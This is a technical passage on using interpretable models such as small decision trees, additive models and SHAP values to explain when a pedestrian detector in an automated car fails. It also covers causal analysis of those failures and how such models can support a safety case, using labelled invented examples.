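The usual measures of complexity are the number of factors, the depth of a tree (the largest number of conditions on any path), the number of leaves and the number of trees. A tree of depth *D* has at most 2<sup>*D*</sup> leaves, so a depth of 6 allows 64 and a depth of 10 allows 1,024. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) capped its trees at a depth of 6 because deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

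The right measure of complexity depends on what the reader has to do. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes the total size of a model from the length of the calculation behind one prediction. An engineer has to read every leaf of a decision tree before approving it for use, but needs to read only one path to investigate a single missed pedestrian.

*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish et al., 2025) measures a tree's complexity by its number of leaves, citing user studies in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to interpret. In one of these studies, deep trees were also easier to interpret than shallow ones with the same number of leaves. This may be because a deep, narrow tree reads like a list of conditions, each of which classifies some of the cases.

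Counts do not capture what the conditions mean. The rule about an x coordinate in *Grand Theft Auto V* had only one condition, but it gave no physical reason for the result.

### Why 98% accuracy can be worthless

For a numerical target such as box shift, the usual measure of explanatory power is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where *y*<sub>i</sub> is the actual shift, *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> the predicted one and *ȳ* the average. An R² of 0 means that the model does no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 means that every prediction is exact. On new scenes R² can be negative, for instance if the model has memorised the old ones.

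For a yes/no target, plain accuracy misleads when errors are rare. Suppose that a detector misses 200 of 10,000 pedestrians, about the rate at which PointPillars missed cars. One introspective model always predicts "detected". Another flags 600 pedestrians, including 150 of the 200 misses:

| | Always "detected" | Flags 600 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Misses predicted | 0% | 75% |
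| F1 score for misses | 0 | 0.375 |
| R² of the predicted miss rate | 0 | 0.17 |

The useless model has the higher accuracy. For the last row, a miss counts as 1 and a detection as 0, and the model predicts a miss rate of 25% for the flagged pedestrians and 0.5% for the rest. R² is then the relative improvement in the Brier score over predicting 2% for everyone. It is only 0.17 because the detector finds three of every four pedestrians even in the flagged group.

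Some F1 scores have the same weakness as accuracy. *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (Fidone, Cascione and Guidotti, 2026) uses a weighted F1 score, which weights each class's score by the size of the class. In one of its data sets, 88% of the cases belong to the same class. A tree with a single leaf, which gives every case the same answer, scored 0.828, and the best tree scored 0.859. For rare detection errors, engineers should therefore report the F1 score for the misses alone.

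### The ceiling that no larger model can pass

Let *Z* stand for all the named factors and *Y* for the target. The law of total variance, which showed why elimination could point to a missing factor, also sets a ceiling on explanatory power:

$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid Z]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The best possible prediction from *Z* is *E*[*Y* | *Z*], the average of *Y* for each combination of factors. A larger model can approximate this average more closely, but it cannot predict *Y* from *Z* better than the average does.

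An invented data set of 800 pedestrians shows the difference between a larger model and a better table. The detector's average box shift, in pixels, is:

| | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 m (200 pedestrians in each group) | 2 | 6 |
| Over 30 m (200 pedestrians in each group) | 6 | 18 |

The variance within each group is 4, and the differences between the groups bring the total to 40. Assume that distance matters only through the 30 m limit. The best trees would then achieve:

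| Factors in the table | Leaves | R² with unlimited data | Expected R² on new pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Distance | 64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Distance and fog | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Distance and fog | 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Distance and fog | 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Distance and fog | 64 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Adding 62 leaves to a tree that uses only distance makes its predictions for new pedestrians slightly worse, because each leaf then averages fewer cases. Adding fog as a second factor raises the highest achievable R² from 0.40 to 0.90. A two-leaf tree can use only one of the two factors, so its R² stays at 0.40, but one or two more leaves are enough to benefit from fog.

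Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026), in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, prove a general result of this kind. For a tree with at most *L* leaves that fits *n* rows as closely as possible, the error above the unavoidable minimum is, up to constant factors, at most

$$E_L + \frac{L \log(nd)}{n}$$

where *d* is the number of factors. *E*<sub>L</sub> is the extra error of the best possible tree of that size. It falls as the tree grows, while the other term, which reflects limited data, rises. With 10,000 rows, going from 15 to 16 factors increases this second term by only about 0.5%, but doubling the leaves doubles it. The proof assumes independent rows, so it does not give reliable figures for driving data, where many rows come from the same scene. It does suggest that trying another plausible factor costs much less data than growing the tree.

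Engineers can't observe the ceiling directly in recorded traffic, but if a large forest reaches an R² of 0.5 on new scenes, the ceiling is probably at least 0.5. In a simulator, they can estimate it by rendering several images for each combination of factors, varying everything else, and measuring how much the detector's results still vary. If the variance is 24 among images with the same factors and 40 overall, the ceiling is 1 − 24/40 = 0.40.

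### 102,400 leaves in a "white box"

Kurzidem and colleagues wanted an introspective model "of reduced complexity and humanly comprehensible" and chose random forests, which they called white-box. Their abstract does not give the size of the forests. A forest of 100 trees, each of depth 10, can have 102,400 leaves. An engineer who spent ten seconds on each leaf would need 284 hours to read them all. Even a single prediction can depend on 1,000 conditions, ten in each tree.

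A forest is white-box only in the weak sense that its inputs have names. Anyone can inspect its conditions, but that is also true of YOLOv5's millions of parameters. In practice, people read summaries of a forest, such as SHAP rankings, which depend on how the researchers fill in unknown factors. The engineer therefore reads an approximation of a model that itself approximates the detector's performance.

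The case for forests is that they predict better and are more stable than single trees. Ponn and colleagues' forest beat their single tree by 5.5 percentage points, though part of that lead may come from recognising scenes. With a single tree, a few new rows of data can give the engineer a different explanation of the same detector.

### Should engineers give up the second model?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that engineers should build models people can understand instead of fitting a second model to explain a black box. She calls it a myth that understandable models are necessarily less accurate. In her team's project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions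 much more than changing the algorithm did.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age and past crimes was equally accurate. One possible reason is that no model can predict rearrest very accurately, so a larger model can improve only slightly on a simple one.

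Rudin limits her claim about accuracy mainly to structured data with meaningful features. Camera images are not this kind of data, and she acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. She thinks developers can still build some interpretability into vision networks without losing accuracy. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) give a reason for caution in *Birds look like cars*. They manipulated a supposedly interpretable network so that it classified birds with 85% accuracy by comparing them with parts of cars.

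No readable replacement for the detector is available yet. The introspective data set, however, is the kind of structured data Rudin has in mind, with columns such as distance and occlusion, so her argument favours a single tree over a forest with SHAP values. Ponn's gap of 5.5 percentage points is some evidence against her view that simple models lose little performance on such data.

Rudin also objects that an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be the original model. If a second model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and nobody knows in advance which cases those are. This objection is weaker for an introspective model that predicts rates. If a leaf predicts that the detector will miss 80% of pedestrians, a miss rate of 50% on new data would show that the leaf is wrong, but the detector finding a single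 pedestrian would not.

She prefers to call many explanations "summaries of predictions", because they show trends without reproducing the original computation. By the same reasoning, an introspective model is a summary of errors. Her warning that engineers now have two models to troubleshoot still applies, which is a strong reason to keep the second one small.

### Better trees without more leaves

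Because the standard "greedy" algorithm never revises a split, its trees are often larger or less accurate than necessary. Optimal tree methods search over whole trees. A common version minimises

$$\text{share of wrong predictions} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}$$

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least 1% of all predictions to be worth including. Babbar and colleagues cite comparisons in which optimal trees were on average 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, and up to 10 points more accurate on some data sets.

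The search can take a very long time because the number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth. Babbar and colleagues found that greedy splits do the most harm near the top of the tree. Their method, SPLIT, therefore searches the first levels thoroughly, assumes greedy splits below them, and then improves the lower branches. On bicycle rental data, SPLIT was almost as accurate as GOSDT, an established optimal method, and took about 10 seconds instead of about 1,000.

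Fidone and colleagues turned trees into points in a continuous space. They fitted a neural network to 20,000 random trees for each data set, then searched the space for trees that combine a high score with few leaves. They call the method TREVIS. The averages over their 18 data sets were:

| Method | Leaves | Weighted F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree | 11.9 | 0.832 |
| GOSDT | 11.1 | 0.841 |
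| TREVIS | 8.9 | 0.841 |
| DL8.5 (optimal, but without a penalty for leaves) | 19.4 | 0.851 |
| Boosted trees, for reference | not given | 0.855 |

The gap between the best single trees and the boosted ensemble is very small, which supports Rudin. But the ensemble's main purpose was to supply cut-offs for the trees, and another complex model might have done better. On the electricity data set, a single DL8.5 tree scored 0.811 and the ensemble 0.784. None of the data sets concerns detection errors, and the weighted F1 score makes differences look smaller when one class is rare.

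Engineers should also change the objective before using these methods on detection errors. Babbar and colleagues minimise the share of wrong predictions. If the detector misses fewer than half of the pedestrians under every condition, the best tree by this standard has one leaf and always predicts "detected". Engineers would have to penalise the tree more heavily for overlooking a miss than for raising a false alarm, or fit it to miss rates.

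Many different trees can be almost equally good. On a data set about home loans, Babbar and colleagues found at least 528 trees whose penalised error was within 0.01 of the best. A safety team can therefore pick a tree whose conditions the car's sensors can measure, or whose limits match the operational design domain, with almost no loss in predictive accuracy. But if the chosen tree leaves out a factor, that is weak evidence that the factor is unimportant, because a nearly equal tree may use it.

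### Adding up curves

An additive model gives each factor its own curve and adds the results:

$$\hat{y} = b + f_1(\text{distance}) + f_2(\text{occlusion}) + f_3(\text{fog}) + \dots$$

An additive model has one curve per factor, so an engineer can plot each curve and read off, for example, how much the expected box shift grows between 20 and 40 m. The whole model fits on a few pages, even if the curves are complicated. Explainable boosting machines, a widely used type of additive model, produce these curves by boosting.

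An additive model can't capture how factors act in combination. In the example with distance and fog, the best additive model starts from the average shift of 8 pixels, adds or subtracts 4 for distance, and does the same for fog. For distant pedestrians in fog, the most dangerous group, it predicts a shift of 16 pixels, but the actual average is 18. Its R² is 0.80, compared with 0.90 for the tree with four leaves. A term for the combination of distance and fog would close the gap, but each such term adds another graph for the reader to interpret.

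Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods on 216 public data sets. For numerical targets, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best, and single decision trees did clearly worse. For yes/no targets, the explainable boosting machine had only a slight lead, and the ranking of methods varied across data sets. Engineers who want to predict box shift should therefore try an additive model, such as an explainable boosting machine, as well as a tree. For predicting whether the network misses a pedestrian, the choice can depend more on which model reviewers find easiest to use. The comparison did not include random forests, so it does not show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model.

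### Extracting a tree from a forest

Engineers can also fit a forest first and then approximate it with a single tree. The idea goes back to Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, whose algorithm Trepan extracted trees from neural networks in the 1990s. An ordinary tree has few rows of data left for choosing splits in its deeper branches, so Trepan generates artificial cases for those branches and uses the network to label them. Osbert Bastani and colleagues proposed a similar method in 2017 that models the distribution of the inputs and samples new cases from it.

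Testing a detector directly on artificial cases would require a new labelled image for each one, which is practical only in a simulator. A forest needs only a row of factors for each case. If only 12 real pedestrians in the table are distant, half hidden and in fog, an engineer can generate thousands of similar rows and have the forest predict the result for each.

The extra rows contain no new information about the detector. They make the tree copy the forest more closely, including its mistakes. They may also combine factors that never occur together, such as snow and a temperature of 27°C, where the forest's predictions are meaningless. The miss rates in the final leaves should therefore come from real cases.

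Engineers also need to compare a tree extracted from a forest with what the detector did, rather than with the forest's predictions. Suppose the tree agrees with a forest like Ponn's on 95% of objects. The forest is right on 82.8%, so the tree could be right on anything from 77.8% to 87.8%. The lower figure would be barely better than the 77.3% for the tree that Ponn and colleagues fitted directly.

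### What people can follow

A small model can still be hard to understand, and only tests with people can show whether it is. In a 2011 study by Johan Huysmans and colleagues, people answered questions faster, more accurately and more confidently with decision tables than with decision trees or sets of rules. An engineer could therefore present a small tree's leaves as a table.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes experiments that varied the size of a set of rules, how often conditions were repeated, and whether a recurring combination of conditions had its own name. In a driving example, "poor visibility" could stand for "fog, or rain at night". The researchers expected such names to save time by shortening the rules.

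*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) tested the same question and found the opposite. People took longer when new concepts had explicit names. Longer explanations and repeated conditions also slowed people down and made them less satisfied. Adding a concept increased response time 1.4 times as much as adding a step in length in one set of estimates, and 2.2 times as much in the other. The effect on the accuracy of people's answers was much smaller. A larger tree may therefore mainly slow reviewers down, at least within the range of sizes tested. It also seems better to write "fog, or rain at night" in full than to invent a term for it.

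The most worrying result for safety is that people who could see a model's calculation were worse at noticing and correcting its sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and Goldstein, 2018) found this in experiments with 3,800 participants, who saw models that worked identically but differed in the number of factors and in whether the calculation was visible. People who saw a clear model with few factors were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when that would have helped them.

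None of these experiments involved engineers reviewing a detector, and those engineers would have more training and more time. But the last result means a safety team cannot assume reviewers will find errors in a tree just because they can read it. The team could test this by planting a few wrong leaves, such as one that reverses the effect of occlusion, and counting how many the reviewers find.

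### Choosing a size and defending it

The safety team can make the tradeoff visible by plotting fidelity on unseen scenes against the number of leaves. It first sets aside some scenes for a final test. It divides the rest into, say, five groups of scenes, fits trees of several sizes to four of the groups, tests them on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has served as the test. A large forest, tested in the same way, serves as the reference. Invented results might look like this, with a standard error of 0.02:

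| Model | R² on unseen scenes |
|---|---|
| Tree with 2 leaves | 0.21 |
| Tree with 4 leaves | 0.34 |
| Tree with 8 leaves | 0.43 |
| Tree with 16 leaves | 0.47 |
| Tree with 32 leaves | 0.48 |
| Tree with 64 leaves | 0.45 |
| Forest with 50,000 leaves | 0.52 |

A common rule is to take the smallest tree within one standard error of the best one, which here has 16 leaves. It keeps about 90% of the forest's explanatory power. If reviewers can handle only 8 leaves, the plot shows a further drop of 0.04, which the team has to argue is acceptable. The forest leaves 48% of the variation unexplained, so adding a new factor could improve the explanation far more than adding any number of leaves.

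Like a SHAP ranking, R² can hide dangerous but rare conditions. If fog affects 1% of pedestrians and raises their risk of being missed from 10% to 50%, splitting on fog raises R² by only about 0.017, less than the standard error in the table. A method that adds a leaf only if it corrects more than 1% of all predictions would never give fog its own leaf. The team should therefore add splits for known rare hazards by hand and check fidelity separately for each, such as nearby pedestrians in fog.

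Each extra leaf also means fewer cases per leaf on average, which weakens any bound on the leaves' error rates, so the team should check that every leaf still holds enough independent cases. It then tests the chosen tree once on the scenes it set aside and reports that score, because the scores it used to choose the tree's size are slightly too favourable.

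## Do the factors that the model names cause the errors?

Even a small tree that predicts well on unseen scenes shows only the conditions under which the detector tends to fail. A factor is a cause if changing it alone would change how often the detector fails. Recorded traffic rarely shows this, because factors change together as the car moves from one street to the next.

### Darkness or district?

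In nuScenes, darkness is correlated with location. *PreSight* (2024) divided the recordings by district and moved part of Holland Village in Singapore into its training data to balance day and night. That part contained 32 of the 99 night scenes.

In a more extreme, invented example, a car records 1,000 pedestrians, and nearly all the night scenes come from the old town:

| | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|
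| Old town | 76 of 190 missed (40%) | 2 of 10 missed (20%) |
| Other districts | 2 of 10 missed (20%) | 79 of 790 missed (10%) |

The detector misses 39% of pedestrians at night and about 10% by day. Darkness could be the reason, but so could the old town's narrow streets and parked cars. Only the ten pedestrians recorded at night in other districts and the ten recorded by day in the old town can separate these explanations. If darkness alone mattered, the detector would miss about 40% of the first group and 10% of the second. If the district alone mattered, these rates would be swapped. The detector missed 20% of each group, which suggests that both factors matter, but with only ten pedestrians per group, the true rate in each could be anywhere from about 3% to 56% (95% confidence). Recording more pedestrians in the old town at night would not help, because both factors are present there.

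The original dataset paper, *nuScenes* (2019), suggests that darkness is not the whole explanation in the real recordings. At night, two camera detectors' scores fell by 55% and 58%, but a lidar detector's score fell too, by 36%. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should affect it much less. The paper notes that night scenes contain very few objects and that people find poorly visible objects harder to label. Either could lower a detector's score.

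### Equally good models with different explanations

A tree with a single split on darkness predicts a miss rate of 39% at night and 10% by day. A tree with a single split on district predicts 39% in the old town and 10% elsewhere. The two trees fit the data equally well, so whether the model explains the misses by darkness or by district depends on an arbitrary choice by the algorithm.

This is the Rashomon effect, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Kuznietsov and colleagues list it as a limitation of their method. Their forest accounts for correlations between factors, and they chose a type of SHAP value meant to reflect the data and not just the forest. They still warn that the explanations may not be causal, and they plan to use causal methods next.

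Engineers can fit several equally accurate models and check whether they rely on the same factors. Agreement shows that a factor is hard to replace, but not that it causes errors. If darkness caused the errors but the table had no column for it, every good model would rely on the district instead.

### Two kinds of SHAP value

SHAP values don't show whether the factors cause the errors either, because when factors are correlated, the values depend on how the calculation fills in unknown factors. Interventional SHAP samples the unknown factors from all pedestrians, while conditional SHAP samples them only from pedestrians who share the known factors. For example, if the known factor is "old town", conditional SHAP fills in the time of day as night in 95% of cases.

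For a pedestrian in the old town at night, each tree predicts a miss rate 23.1 percentage points above the average of 15.9%. The two methods divide these points as follows:

| Method | Tree that splits on darkness | Tree that splits on district |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Darkness 23.1, district 0 | Darkness 0, district 23.1 |
| Conditional | Darkness 12.3, district 10.8 | Darkness 10.8, district 12.3 |

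The interventional values correctly show which factor each tree uses, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the same detector. The conditional values are more stable but assign importance to a factor that the tree doesn't use. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar two-factor example to argue that conditional values can mislead.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the dispute over whether to use the interventional or the conditional method. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional method for almost all uses because the conditional one treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional method tests a model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. For example, a forest might have to predict misses at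 midnight in a district that the car visited only by day.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. In a model of loan defaults, changing the factors with the highest interventional values lowered an applicant's predicted risk much faster than changing those with the highest conditional values. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional values identified more of the 40 because they spread credit among correlated genes, including some that the model had left out.

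By this reasoning, an engineer who wants to know which inputs a forest uses needs interventional values, while one who wants candidate factors to test on the road may do better with conditional values. Neither kind identifies a cause of the detector's errors. Despite its name, the interventional method changes only an input to the forest, not the actual lighting on the street.

### Changing one condition in a simulator

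The most direct remedy is to change the condition itself, for example by rendering the same 200 pedestrians in the same old-town streets at noon and at night. Suppose the detector finds 30 of them only at noon and 6 only at night. Darkness then raises the miss rate by 12 percentage points ((30 − 6)/200). If darkness made no difference, each of these 36 pedestrians would be equally likely to be found only at noon or only at night, and the chance of 30 or more being found only at noon would be about 1 in 29,000. The conclusion applies only to the simulator's version of night. The Lamarr Institute used the same approach when it moved a single pedestrian around a CARLA scene.

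Recent studies apply the same idea to the planner, the part of the system that chooses the car's path. *What Do They See?* (2026) erases one object at a time from real camera images, fills the gap with generated background, and measures how far the planned path shifts. Engineers could test a detector with similar edits, as long as the edits themselves do not confuse the network.

Removing one thing at a time can miss causes, however. If two objects each force the car to stop, it will still stop when only one is removed. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) therefore starts with an empty scene and adds each object separately, which reveals both causes. The same problem can arise when testing a detector. If a pedestrian is in the dark and mostly hidden behind a parked car, and either condition is enough for the detector to miss them,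 turning on a street lamp or moving the car won't fix the error on its own. An engineer should therefore also start with a well-lit, fully visible pedestrian and add each condition separately.

### Comparing near-identical pedestrians

If engineers cannot repeat a scene, they can look for pairs of pedestrians who differ in one factor and are otherwise as similar as possible. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) tested this method on 24,424 pedestrians in the CARLA simulator in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*. They tested a network that labels every pixel of an image, and measured its IoU for each pedestrian. The network did worst on two of the simulator's pedestrian models, numbers 9 and 23.

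To find out whether the figures themselves were the problem, they paired each pedestrian with the most similar one of another model, judged by distance, visibility, size and position in the image. They discarded pairs that were not similar enough. The comparisons with model 4, which the network handled well, gave these differences in average IoU:

| Weak model | All pedestrians | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
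| 9 | 0.163 | 0.009 |
| 23 | 0.183 | 0.222 |

The difference almost disappeared for model 9, so these pedestrians had mostly been in harder situations. It grew slightly for model 23. Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that more training images of model 23 could help, while more of model 9 probably would not.

Matching pedestrians on the wrong factor can hide a cause of the errors. If model 9 were a child, for example, its small size could be why the network does badly, and matching by size would hide this effect. Engineers should match pedestrians on conditions that merely accompany the factor, not on its consequences. The study excluded pedestrians whom the network missed completely, so it explains poor outlines rather than misses.

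The scenes were simulated, but the method needs only a table of factors, so it would also work on recorded traffic. Good pairs are harder to find in recorded traffic, however. In the old-town example, no more than ten of the 190 pedestrians recorded at night could each be paired with a different pedestrian recorded in the same district by day.

### Drawing causes as a network

A Bayesian network represents factors as nodes connected by arrows. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows run from causes to effects. Experts usually draw the arrows, and the probabilities come from recorded data.

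Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, show why the arrows matter. In their example, the weather affects both how bright an object is and whether a camera detector misses it. The first formula gives the miss rate that engineers would observe at brightness *l*, and the second gives the rate if they could set the brightness to *l* in all weather *w*:

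$$P(\text{miss} \mid l) = \sum_w P(\text{miss} \mid l, w)\,P(w \mid l)$$

$$P(\text{miss} \mid do(l)) = \sum_w P(\text{miss} \mid l, w)\,P(w)$$

The notation *do* stands for an intervention. With the illustrative probabilities in the paper, the results are:

| Brightness | Observed miss rate | Miss rate after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

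In the example, bright objects look safest because 82.5% of them appear in sunshine, compared with 60% of all objects. In the same weather, the detector has the lowest miss rate at medium brightness. An engineer who relied on the observed rates would brighten the camera images, which would slightly raise the overall miss rate, from 5.5% to 5.66%. Adjusting them towards medium brightness would slightly lower it, to 5.39%.

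The second formula also works for the old town, if district is the only common cause. One fifth of the pedestrians are in the old town, so the miss rate would be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20% = 24% if it were always night, and 12% if it were always day. Darkness would then add 12 percentage points, not the 29 observed. But the 20% is based on only ten pedestrians. The range for that group is 3% to 56%, so the miss rate for permanent night could be from about 10% to 52%.

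In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) used real lidar recordings, mostly from European highways. Two experts drew a network in which occlusion, truncation (part of the object lies outside the view) and reflection lead to missed objects. An algorithm then picked out scenes with unusually many results that were improbable under the network, and the experts looked for a reason. They suggested traffic density, but also cars loaded on a trailer and errors in the labels.

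Adding traffic density reduced the number of unexplained scenes by about 25% for misses and about 50% for occlusion. The experts concluded that dense traffic affects both, so part of the link between occlusion and misses may come from traffic density. They rejected another candidate, whether a vehicle was parked or moving, because adding it increased the number of unexplained scenes by 29%.

This test measures how well the network fits the data, so the direction of the arrows still depends on the experts' judgement. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a missing third factor could explain the apparent effect of traffic density. The 2025 paper, which shares an author with theirs, classifies their work as using a causal structure but drawing only correlational conclusions from it.

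In their earlier paper, *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) predicted misses with an accuracy of about 75%. To find what caused the misses, they calculated how probable a condition was given a miss, but that probability also depends on how common the condition is. In the old-town example, 51% of the misses happen by day because the car recorded four times as many pedestrians by day, not because daylight causes misses.

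Real causal evidence on detectors is still scarce. Gansch and colleagues used no data from an actual system and name using such data as the next step. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) lists biases in data collection, along with weather and traffic density, among the common causes that can mislead an analysis, but it is also about planners rather than detectors.

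### Which decisions need a cause?

An association between the factors and the errors is enough for deciding where the car may drive, provided that it holds in those places. If a manufacturer switches the system off in the old town at night, it avoids the situation with the 40% miss rate, whatever causes the misses. An association is also enough for reacting to uncertainty while the car is driving, and Groß and colleagues state that their methods for doing this ignore the causes of the uncertainty.

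The restriction can fail if the manufacturer chooses the wrong factor and then changes where or when the car drives. Suppose the manufacturer excludes only the old town, but darkness is the real cause of the errors. The restriction works as long as the car rarely drives elsewhere at night. If the manufacturer extends its night service to the other districts, the detector will miss about 40% of pedestrians there as well.

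The team needs to know what causes the errors to decide which data or sensor to add. If darkness causes them, an infrared camera or more night images from any district could help. If parked cars cause them, an infrared camera would waste money, and the detector needs more images of partly hidden people, which the team can take by day.

A causal network can also show which sensor to improve. In a second invented example by Gansch and colleagues, dense traffic hides objects from one sensor and directly impairs another. About 82% of the traffic's effect on misses came through the second sensor alone, and only 2% came through occlusion at the first. So the team should work on the second sensor, even though occlusion is strongly associated with misses.

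The easiest way to find the cause of the misses in the old town may be to include pedestrians at night in other districts in the next recordings. With 200 of them, from enough separate scenes, engineers could measure the miss rate there to within about 7 percentage points, which would be enough to tell a rate of 10% from one of 40%.

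## What can an introspective model contribute to a safety case?

Engineers who know why a detector misses pedestrians can decide what to restrict or repair, but the manufacturer must also convince others, such as an approval authority, that the car is safe enough. It does this with a safety case, in which engineers divide the claim that the car is acceptably safe into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence such as a test report. Arguments linking the evidence to the claims explain why the evidence is sufficient.

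Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through a safety case for a YOLO network that detects traffic signs. Safety engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. From this they derive requirements for the network, such as detecting a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 m.

Suppose a car passes 1,000 stop signs and records equally many frames of each. The network meets the requirement whether it misses each sign in one frame out of 20 or misses 50 of the signs in all of their frames. The first case is probably harmless, but in the second the car may drive through 50 junctions without stopping. An introspective model can help distinguish these cases by showing, for instance, that most of the misses happen in fog.

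### A safety argument for pedestrian detection

A safety case for pedestrian detection could rest on the claim that the detector finds pedestrians reliably enough throughout the operational design domain. An introspective model could help to support five narrower claims:

| Use of the introspective model | Claim it supports | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding triggering conditions | The team knows the conditions in which the detector often misses pedestrians | A hazard analysis for conditions without a column in the table, and tests that change one condition at a time |
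| Limiting where the car may drive | Within the limits, the detector misses few enough pedestrians | A new test of the detector within the limits, and proof that the car can recognise them |
| Choosing tests | The tests include the detector's weakest conditions | Some tests chosen without the model, and data on how common each condition is |
| Directing data collection | The training data cover the weak conditions | Better results on new images after retraining, with no losses elsewhere |
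| Checking the detector while driving | The car notices when the detector is unreliable and reacts in time | Bounds on the error rate, reliable sensors, and tests of the car's reaction |

Engineers can find some triggering conditions without any test data. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) consider a pedestrian about to step out between two parked cars. They identify the hidden pedestrian as a triggering condition by reasoning about the scene, and derive a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. An introspective model could estimate how much the miss rate rises when the pedestrian is half hidden and whether distance makes it worse, but it can't show that the list of triggering conditions is complete.

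To set limits, a manufacturer could use the invented tree with three leaves and lower the car's speed so that it relies on the detector only up to 30 m. That removes 150 of the 200 misses, but the detector still misses 7% of the nearer pedestrians, which is far too many unless another sensor finds them. The engineers should then test the detector on new pedestrians within whatever limits they choose. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, they need about 300 independent pedestrians with no misses. The introspective model only helps the engineers choose the limits, so the safety claim rests on this test.

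Tests chosen with the model give a distorted average miss rate. If engineers test 100 pedestrians from each of the three leaves, they will measure a miss rate of about 39%, although the rate over all pedestrians in the data is 20%. They have to weight each leaf's miss rate by how often its conditions occur on the road. They should also choose some tests at random, because tests chosen with the model target only the weaknesses it already describes.

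In data collection, an introspective model is mainly useful for setting priorities. Hawkins requires images for every viable combination of six features, including rain, fog and glare. The levels he lists allow up to 1,728 combinations. His 52,000 images show 43 classes of sign, so on average there is less than one image of each class per combination. An introspective model could show which combinations the network handles worst, and the team could collect images of those first.

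If the introspective model is wrong in any of these four uses, the team may waste effort or overlook a weakness, but later tests of the detector can still reveal the problem. A run-time check lacks this safeguard. If the model wrongly classifies the detector as reliable, the car keeps its speed, so this use needs the strongest evidence.

### Evidence about the introspective model itself

The safety case also has to justify relying on the introspective model. A useful precedent from medicine is *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), in which Jia, McDermid and colleagues built a partial safety case for a neural network that predicts when intensive care patients can come off a ventilator. They chose the network over logistic regression, a much simpler model, because it had a higher AUROC (0.92 compared with 0.83), and explained it afterwards.

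They ranked the types of patient data by their influence on the network's predictions. Sedation and the oxygen setting ranked high, as doctors would expect, while gender and ethnicity hardly mattered. The safety case must support this ranking with claims that the ranking method was suitable and that clinical evidence agrees with the result.

Jia and colleagues also tested how easily the prediction for one patient would change. In the examples they generated, at least five of the 25 inputs had to change before the network reversed its prediction. They marked the robustness claim as unfinished, because results for one patient cannot show that the network is robust in general.

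An introspective model for pedestrian detection would need at least four supporting claims:

- The factor labels are accurate enough in every relevant condition, by day and by night.
- The model's predictions match the detector's results on unseen scenes, including in rare but dangerous conditions.
- Each leaf that the argument relies on contains enough independent cases.
- The model describes the current version of the detector. Jia and colleagues likewise advise developers to generate explanations again whenever they update a network.

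If the four claims are independent and each is 95% certain, the probability that all of them hold is 81%. A false claim would remove this part of the safety case's support, but it would not make the detector unsafe.

Nolte and colleagues draw on a 2023 paper by Burton and Herd, which traces the uncertainty in safety arguments to the definition of the inputs and requirements, the data, and the performance of the learned model. These three sources resemble the levels at which Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiß looked for insufficiencies. An introspective model can reduce the uncertainty at each level, but it also adds some, because its own factors, data and fit may be inadequate.

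### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

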